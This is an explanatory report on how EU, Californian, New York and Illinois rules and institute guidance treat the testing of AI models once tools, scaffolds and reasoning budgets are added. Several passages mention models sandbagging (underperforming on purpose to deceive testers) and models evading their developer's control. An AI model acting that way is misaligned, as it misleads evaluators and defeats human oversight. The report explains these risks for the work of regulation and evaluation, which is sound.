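# Regulatory expectations for evaluating AI models with tools and post-release enhancements

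## What is being tested, and which texts apply

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release to find out what the models can do, above all whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or cause harm on a similar scale. Governments have begun to ask for these tests, or at least an account of them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed relevant laws, and government institutes have published advice on how to test. All of these bodies face the same practical difficulty, which is that people almost always use a model as part of a product that connects it to other software, and both the developer and its customers can keep changing that software long after the tests are over.

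### The model and what surrounds it

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. On its own it does only this, so it cannot open files, load web pages or keep a record of past conversations.

A coding assistant shows how much the rest of the product matters. Suppose a programmer reports that a shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. Given only that report, the bare model produces a plausible fix in a single attempt, without the shop's code in its input. In the assistant, a program around the model sends it the report and a list of available functions. The model first outputs a request for the payment file, which the program fetches and adds to the next input. The model then outputs an edit and a request to run the shop's tests. The program runs them, two fail, and it adds the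 error message to the next input. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the assistant works from the actual code, gets feedback on its mistakes and has more than one try, so it may easily fix a bug that the bare model cannot.

The *scaffold* is the program around the model. It calls the model repeatedly, passes it tool results and manages its context, which is the text the model works from at a given moment. *Tool access* is the set of outside functions the model can call, such as a browser, a code runner or another company's service. An *agent* is a system that works in this loop of model calls and tool results and chooses its own steps towards a goal. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, uses much the same terms.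 The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

*Affordance* is a wider term than tool access. A model's affordances are everything its setting lets it do, including its tools, computing power and degree of autonomy. Two coding assistants can have the same tools but very different affordances if one can only suggest edits for a programmer to approve and the other can publish them to the live shop without approval.

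*Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while answering or acting, as opposed to during training. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both use more of it. This matters to a tester because extra attempts can raise the success rate. Suppose the model repairs the checkout fault one time in five, and the shop's tests reliably distinguish good repairs from bad ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20 per cent for one attempt, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its errors, so repetition usually helps less than this. Success still tends to rise with compute, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets.

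Before testers can trust a low score, they therefore need *elicitation*, the technical work of bringing out what a model can do, such as rewording the instructions, improving the scaffold or raising the reasoning effort. *Under-elicitation* is testing so weakly that the result falls below what others could get from the same model. The opposite error is tuning the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which can make the score too high to hold elsewhere. The Network warns of both errors, and adds that elicitation need not always aim at the upper limit of a model's ability. Measuring how a product performs for ordinary customers takes a different level of effort from measuring the worst that a skilled attacker could do with it.

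The *configuration* is the exact combination of model version, scaffold, tools, settings and budget under test. According to the Network, two companies that run the same underlying model for customers can deliver materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows shorter inputs or stores the weights at lower precision. Whether the model's safeguards were on also matters. A score describes the configuration tested, so a reader who has only the model's name and the score cannot tell whether the result applies to the product on sale.

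### Three kinds of enhancement after release

A *post-release enhancement* is anything added after release that makes a model more capable, whoever adds it. The coding assistant can gain abilities in three different ways.

Some months after launch, a developer may give its assistant a web browser or let it reason for an hour instead of a minute. The developer knows about the change in advance and controls the date, so it can rerun its tests first, though whether it must do so is a legal question.

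A customer may build the model into its own software. For example, a bank might connect the model to its internal code, write its own scaffold and give the resulting system access to payment systems. The developer may see the requests that reach its servers, but it often knows little about what happens to the answers. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it does not see the requests either. Legislators anticipated this kind of use. The text of California's law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software".

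An agent may also find and install a third-party skill itself. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that equips an agent for a particular job. For example, an assistant that has to convert an unfamiliar file format might search a public library of skills and install one. Nobody at the developer or the customer chose that skill, and the agent finishes the job with a different configuration from the one it started with. A tester can let an agent install skills during a test, but cannot list every skill that third parties will publish later.

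### The texts and their legal force

In Europe the binding text is the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with heavier duties under Article 55 for models that carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code is one way to meet those heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission's list, in a copy of September 2026, has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and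 Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories will have little to do under the Safety and Security chapter, since it concerns only the few providers of systemic-risk models.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to a model and have a model recalled. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out these powers. Article 101 of the Act also allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

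The United States has no federal counterpart. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", adopts a voluntary standard for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The binding American rules come from three states.

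California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it. An April 2026 Mondaq notice on the final text says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the signing said the Attorney General could bring civil actions, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

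Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The penalties have the same maximums as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect in stages. Annual disclosure statements are due from 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and commission an independent audit begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the whistleblower duties begin in 2027, but the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says they begin in 2028.

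All three states use the same threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and their laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, but not new tools, better scaffolds or larger reasoning budgets. A smaller model with an excellent scaffold can therefore stay outside the statute, however capable the combination is.

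The remaining texts are advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments until 31 March. The Network's July guide still cites NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. The guide also summarises UK AISI's published approach to elicitation. It excludes tests of agents, where tools and scaffolds matter most, and refers readers elsewhere for them.

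| Text | Date and status in December 2026 | Legal force | Coverage | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; heavier duties for systemic risk | European Commission since 2 August 2026: information requests, model access, recalls, fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
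| The Code | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; a recognised way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories with systemic-risk models | European Commission, through the Act |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Binding | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
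| New York RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, later amended; starts 1 January 2027 | Binding once in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations available in New York | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; starts 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Binding once in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General only; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
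| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, 30 January 2026 | Voluntary | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | None |
| UK AISI guidance on elicitation | 2025 | Voluntary | Evaluators who choose to use it | None |
| The Network's best-practice guide | July 2026 | Voluntary | Outside evaluators running automated tests | None |

The American rows are the most likely to change. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight for California, but the proposal is not law (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would override some state rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would displace only state laws less strict than itself. Morrison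 Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in state laws that let a developer follow a federal standard instead of a state one, once the state has recognised it as at least equivalent. These clauses cover only incident reports in California and New York, but in Illinois they also cover the safety framework and the audit, so a federal testing standard could one day count there without a new state law.

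These texts take three approaches to a model that can gain abilities after its tests. The European approach requires signatories to draw out the model's full capability and keep a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. The American statutes require developers to disclose their own methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. The institutes offer voluntary technical guidance on how to run a sound test.

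## The European approach: a duty to draw out the model's full capability

European law has one short clause on how to test the most powerful models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The "tools" in this clause are the testers' instruments, not the functions that a model can call. The article does not mention scaffolds, reasoning budgets or elicitation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) calls the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out their duties.

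The Act does mention a model's own tools, but in its rules for classifying models as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission designates it after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives examples of those criteria, including a model's level of autonomy, its number of users and "the tools it has access to".

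The second route matters for smaller models because the operations count stops at deployment, so a good scaffold added later doesn't raise it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of larger ones, and it can take the model's tools into account. But Annex XIII covers only designation, not which tools testers should give a model.

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. CSET describes adherence to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as bringing a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by expert working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and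 colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory therefore cannot defend weak tests simply by pointing to its signature.

### How tools enter the risk assessment

A signatory first identifies the serious harms its model could cause and writes scenarios of how each might happen. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A cyber scenario might involve a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The choice of scenario determines how hard the testers must try to draw out the model's capabilities.

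Tools come in at the first step. In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of risk, and tools appear twice. The model capabilities they list include the ability to use tools, including "computer use", which means operating ordinary software through its interfaces. The affordances include access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. They also list the level of human oversight.

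A model can have a capability without the matching affordance. For example, it may be very good at operating a command line while the developer's chat product does not provide one. When a customer connects the model to a command line, the model gains the affordance without any change to its weights. A signatory that looked only at the chat product would miss this source of risk. However, the list doesn't require anyone to run a test with a particular tool, because its entries are only potential sources of risk for the signatory to consider.

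Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), affordances or effects. They can choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, attacks by specialist testers and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. They must also include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions. This is especially useful for agents. For example, an open-ended tester might notice that a model can use its code runner to reach a second machine that nobody meant to expose, which a test that scores only whether the model breaks into one server would miss.

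Appendix 3 sets quality standards for these tests, including a standard for elicitation. These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market and again after certain later changes. They do not apply to the "lighter-touch" tests that signatories also run between full assessments. A quick automated check halfway through training can therefore use a simple prompt and no tools without breaching the Code.

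### Six levers and two aims

Under the central duty, in Appendix 3.2, signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by *sandbagging* (performing below its ability during a test).

Both problems make the score too low, but they need different remedies. A model that fails because it cannot see an error message may succeed once the scaffold passes the message on. A model that underperforms when it recognises a test may keep doing so however many tools it has, so testers may need to disguise the test or train the model further.

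Samwald and colleagues name six things that testers can adjust. The hospital scenario shows what each could mean in practice.

| Lever | What the testers change | Example in a simulated hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | How much the model can reason, and how often it can try | Let it reason for an hour, or make twenty attempts |
| Rate limits | The cap on requests in a given period | Raise the cap so that many copies can work at once |
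| Scaffolding | The program around the model | Add a log of failed steps, so the model does not repeat them |
| Tools | The outside functions it can call | Provide a command line and a network scanner |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on selected examples | Train it on solved security exercises, or train away its refusals |
| Prompt engineering | The instructions | Break the task into stages and revise them after failures |

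The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that developers already report using several of these levers. The Code doesn't require all six, because it introduces them with "such as", which makes them examples. Samwald and colleagues use "including" to set a minimum, as their glossary explains. A signatory can therefore leave out fine-tuning if its other techniques are at the state of the art and still minimise under-elicitation.

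The glossary also limits how far elicitation must go. It defines model elicitation as technical work to systematically enhance a model so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" means that testers have to look for what a skilled user could realistically get the model to do, rather than everything it might do with unlimited money and a perfect scaffold. For most agent tasks, a low score from one plain prompt would not meet this definition, but deciding which capabilities are realistically attainable requires judgement.

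### The two minimum duties

Appendix 3.2 also sets a minimum below the general standard. Signatories must at least match both the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and the setting in which they expect people to use the model.

Under the first part, the effort required of testers depends on the attacker's skill. If the attacker is a lone amateur with an ordinary subscription, testers might need only persistent prompting and publicly available scaffolds. If the attacker is the criminal group, they need people who can build a scaffold for breaking into networks, and a budget for long runs. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model, so testers would normally need to fine-tune it too.

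Because signatories write their own scenarios, one that considers only amateur attackers has an easier test to run than one that considers professionals, even for the same model. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk, so the choice can be challenged, but Appendix 3.2 does not define a standard attacker for each risk.

Samwald and colleagues did quantify one attacker, but for a different part of the Code. When signatories plan how to protect their model weights from theft, the outside threats they must consider include a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months on the operation, has a budget of up to €1 million and already owns major attack infrastructure. A signatory could also use this profile for its elicitation work, although Appendix 3.2 does not require it. The profile would be a demanding one for the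 hospital scenario.

The second part of the minimum requirement concerns ordinary use. The test setting must match "the expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Two kinds of integration indicate what that context is likely to be.

One kind consists of integrations "planned or considered" for the model itself. Suppose a developer releases a chat model in March while its product team is considering, but has not approved, a version with a browser for the summer. A test without a browser would leave out part of the expected use context. The word "considered" extends the duty beyond approved products, but it is unclear whether a single mention of a hoped-for integration in an internal document is enough.

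The other kind is integrations that people currently use with similar models. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. This can include a competitor's model, so if the competitor's customers have connected that model to a popular program for testing network security, the signatory may have to test its own model with an equivalent program.

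This duty applies only if the signatory knows of the integration and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. Two other measures in the Code make it harder to avoid the duty by staying ignorant. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to look beyond their own model for information about each risk, through methods such as web searches and market analyses, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use that information when they design their tests. A signatory that overlooked a widely advertised product would have trouble explaining why. The second condition is less clear, because the Code does not settle whether forbidding a use by contract is enough to exclude it when the use remains possible.

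Meeting one part of the floor does not meet the other. A hospital's own IT assistant might have wide access to internal systems but a cautious scaffold and a small budget, while a criminal group might have an aggressive scaffold and no internal access, so testers may need two configurations to match both. An attacker who took over the IT assistant would have both the access and the hostile intent, and testers would need a third configuration if the signatory included that scenario. This is consistent with the principles at the start of the Code, under which assessments should include other software and computing resources "as reasonably foreseeable".

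### What "state of the art" and "model" mean

Much of the strength of Appendix 3.2 comes from two glossary definitions. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

Because of this difference, a developer cannot defend its testing simply by showing that competitors use the same methods. For example, all the large developers might test cyber skills with the same scaffold until a university group publishes one that doubles the success rate. A developer that keeps the common scaffold would still follow best practice, since its competitors accept it, but it might no longer meet the standard for elicitation. The standard therefore rises whenever the field advances, without any amendment to the Code. This creates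 uncertainty for developers, because the definition has no transition period and does not settle whether the forefront includes methods that a competitor keeps secret.

The Code leaves some room for less effort. According to its first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by less advanced means. A small model that fails every basic step of a cyberattack, even with generous help, might meet that condition. Another recital makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. But Appendix 3.2 contains no exception, and a signatory that relied on the first recital would still need evidence strong enough to rule the risk out. Using results from weak elicitation as that evidence would be circular, because it would assume that stronger elicitation would not reveal the risk.

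The definition of "model" matters as much for tools as the definition of "state of the art". One model can have many versions, and Samwald and colleagues mention "versions with access to different tools". A chat version without tools and an agent version with a browser and code runner can thus count as different versions of one model, even if their weights are identical. In risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

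A signatory therefore cannot test only the plain chat version and apply the result to the agent. It must also test a version without safeguards, as well as the finished product. This is often a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the finished product refuses every step of the hospital break-in, it scores zero, but that score reflects how well the safeguards worked in the test. An attacker who removed them might still have a capable assistant.

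### Rigour, time and outside evaluators

Better elicitation does not by itself make a test sound. Appendix 3.1 therefore requires three further qualities, and Samwald and colleagues suggest ways to demonstrate each of them:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as possible in the test setting. Testers can use large samples, keep test questions out of the training data, inspect the model's outputs in detail and repeat the test with stronger or weaker prompts.
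- *External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers can describe the test environment and record how it differs from the real world.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results under the same conditions. A signatory can securely give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its test code, data and elicitation techniques.

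These qualities also help protect against the opposite error, tuning a scaffold to the scored tasks, especially if testers keep separate tasks for development. A record of the environment is particularly useful when testing agents, because small details such as a blocked website or a short time limit can stop the model from finishing a task it could otherwise do.

Appendix 3.4 covers the skills and resources that teams need for good elicitation. The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications or three years of work in a relevant field can show. Signatories must give the teams adequate access to the model, which may include its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel runs and repeats.

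Engineering support is also on the list. Samwald and colleagues warn that software bugs and refusals could make capability estimates artificially low. For example, if the scaffold cuts off long outputs, a model may appear unable to write a working program. An engineer who reads the records can find the fault and rerun the test. Otherwise, the risk assessment would understate the model's capability.

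Time is the only resource for which the Code gives a figure. As an example, it says that at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. Because the figure is only an example, a shorter period doesn't automatically breach the Code, but a developer that gave its testers three days before a release would need a good reason. Four weeks is also short for a new and complicated agent test, and under the Code, adequate time depends partly on how novel the method is.

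Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have the model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and they need significant expertise in the risk and proper information security. Signatories must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Outside evaluators could notice weak elicitation that an internal team has missed, but only if they get enough of all four.

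One of the two exceptions applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or minor differences. It must also have no known difference in characteristics, including affordances, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. For these comparisons, "model" means a single version. A version with equal benchmark scores but much wider tool access might therefore fail the third condition.

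A signatory can use a comparison with a reference model in place of an outside test, even if nobody fully elicited the reference model's capabilities. A reference model can qualify either by completing the full assessment or by having been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and one that qualifies by date may never have gone through elicitation to the standard of Appendix 3.2. Two requirements limit this weakness. The signatory must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and a new model that clearly surpasses every reference model cannot use the exception.

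### What the AI Office receives

A signatory explains its assessment in a *Model Report*, which it must generally give to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the signatory elicited the model's capabilities. It must also describe the tasks and scoring, and compare results across model versions and test settings.

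The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Suppose the model succeeds in none of the simulated hospital break-ins with its safeguards on, and in 40 per cent after full elicitation. The AI Office can see from this comparison that the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards. If both figures were near zero, the signatory could argue that the model lacked the ability, and the main question would become how good the elicitation was.

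To help the AI Office judge that quality, signatories must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss rare events. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its runs, five random samples have less than a one in four chance of including a success. Signatories must therefore also supply any individual records that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for it.

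Other parts of the report help identify gaps in the configuration. The signatory must explain its assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems, and describe the access and resources its testers had. Under Measure 7.4, it must include available reports from outside evaluators or justify their absence. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep records for the AI Office, including a detailed description of known integrations and its reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method. Smaller companies may give less detail in their Model Reports.

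The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. Outsiders may know a developer's conclusion without knowing which scaffold or budget the developer used for elicitation. Most of the checking therefore falls to the AI Office's staff, who have the fuller account.

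### Why the drafters left the wording open

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains in its opening why the text is more flexible than a test specification with fixed tools and budgets.

They argued mainly that AI changes too quickly. They wanted a "future-proof" text that would let the AI Office improve its judgement of compliance as new information arrived, and they proposed referring to sources that change over time, such as standards and official guidance. A list of tools from early 2025 would have become outdated fairly soon, and developers could have kept using it because the Code required it.

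The drafters also wanted to prevent circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, which are measurable stand-ins for what actually matters. If the Code required ten attempts per task, a developer could comply by running ten poor attempts, even if its customers routinely ran a hundred good ones. The aim is a test that does not understate the model's capability, and the number of attempts is only a rough substitute for that. The drafters decided against key performance indicators for the whole Code and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

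They also hoped that companies would compete to improve their safety methods. This idea remains in the published Code. If a provider can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method should count as an advance in the state of the art.

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues also call for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim, here assessing and reducing systemic risk. On this reading, a developer would have only a weak reason not to test an agent that can install new skills if it argued that this is not among the six levers in Appendix 3.2. The levers are only examples, and skipping the test could hide a real capability.

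The best argument against the drafters' approach is their own principle, in the same draft, that measures should be specific and that providers "should have a clear understanding of how to meet" them. For elicitation, this aim conflicts with flexibility. A testing team can understand that it must minimise under-elicitation and still not know whether another week of work is necessary.

The drafters expected others to supply some of the missing detail. Their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. They also wanted the AI Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission has described as a way to apply the Code coherently. In July 2026, the taskforce discussed how providers can use data on actual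 use to assess risks after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Open wording works best with this kind of support, because a general duty becomes easier to apply as examples and decisions accumulate.

### What the Code does not specify

Four omissions matter most to someone who has to plan a test.

Appendix 3.2 ties the choice of tools to the attacker and the expected use, but it does not set a minimum list of tools for any risk. For the hospital scenario, one signatory might provide only a command line, while another might add a network scanner, a database of known software flaws and a second AI model to check the work. Both could claim to match the tools of a criminal group. To decide between them, the AI Office would need evidence about what such groups use.

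The Code also sets no budget for evaluations. It requires "adequate" computing resources and "sufficiently long" runs, but gives no figure in money, hours or units of text. A fixed sum would be a poor solution, since prices fall and tasks differ, but the Code has no relative measure either, such as the amount a realistic attacker would spend on the same task.

The Code also leaves the number of attempts open, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a model breaks into the simulated network in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent after ten attempts and 87 per cent after a hundred. The gap would still be large if the model repeated some of its errors. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore report very different results. Their Model Reports would show which method each had used, but the Code does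 not determine which is right.

Finally, the Code gives no rule for when to stop. The duty to minimise under-elicitation has no natural end point, because testers can always try another prompt, fix another weakness in the scaffold or buy more computing time. They might reasonably stop when several different improvements no longer raise the score, or when the model remains far below the level of concern despite a serious effort. They might also stop simply because the release date has arrived. The Code does not specify which of these reasons is acceptable. It does require a safety margin between the measured risk and the unacceptable level, to allow for possible under-elicitation. If scores were still rising when testing ended, the signatory would need a wider margin or a strong justification.

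## The American statutes: a duty to disclose the developer's own method

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a document describing how they assess dangerous capabilities, but let each developer choose the method. Unlike the Code, none of the three laws requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods. Earlier texts in California and New York would have required developers to account for added software in their tests, and New York's also covered extra computing power, but neither text is law today.

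### SB 53: the framework and the report

Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on the developer's size. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a set of documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

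The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Five bear directly on testing:

- how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice
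- how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures

The other five are safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

The verb "approaches" gives developers wide discretion over how much detail to disclose. A company could write that it measures cyber risk with automated tasks, compares the scores with a threshold and sends the results to a senior committee. That describes an approach, but readers would not learn whether the model had access to a command line during the tasks or how many attempts it was allowed.

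A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so publishing a promise about testing in the framework makes it enforceable. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can change it, even to lower its testing standard. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The second document is the *transparency report*, which a developer must publish no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its framework.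 It can put all this in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish alongside a new model.

For the simulated hospital break-in, a large developer might report that the model stayed below its threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that an outside firm took part in two of the five tests. That report would cover the assessment, the result and the outside firm's role without naming a scaffold or a budget. The California Legislature encouraged, but expressly did not require, developers to disclose more, in line with industry best practice. In Europe, the same company would have to explain its elicitation to the AI Office and give it samples of the model's outputs.

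Developers may also redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Details of a scaffold could plausibly qualify for redaction, since a good scaffold for breaking into networks is useful to criminals and may also be commercially valuable.

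Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This could matter a good deal for agents, because a company may give agents used by its own staff wider access to code and machines than those used by customers. The summaries are confidential, and the act specifies their contents no more closely than those of the public report.

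### Which harms count as catastrophic

These duties all concern "catastrophic risk", so its definition sets the limits of what a developer must assess. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

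- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight makes the scaffold relevant, even though the word never appears. If the criminal group in the hospital scenario uses a chat model and approves every command before running it, the attack probably falls outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it does, because people supervise it throughout. If the group connects the same model to a scaffold that runs commands without approval, the attack can fall inside the clause. A developer that tested only the chat version would learn little about the risk the clause describes.

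The definition also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Agents always combine a model with other software, but they aren't automatically exempt, because the exclusion depends on what the model contributed. If the model in the hospital scenario finds the weak server and plans the route to the patient records, it contributes materially, regardless of who wrote the scaffold. The exclusion probably applies if the group's own program does all of that and the model only translates the ransom note.

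The hard cases lie between the two. A model might supply one step out of ten in a program that could perhaps have found another way. The act does not define a material contribution, so a developer would have to judge whether that risk belongs in its assessment. The same wording now appears in most American texts on the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the definitions in California and New York as identical, and the exclusion also appears in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

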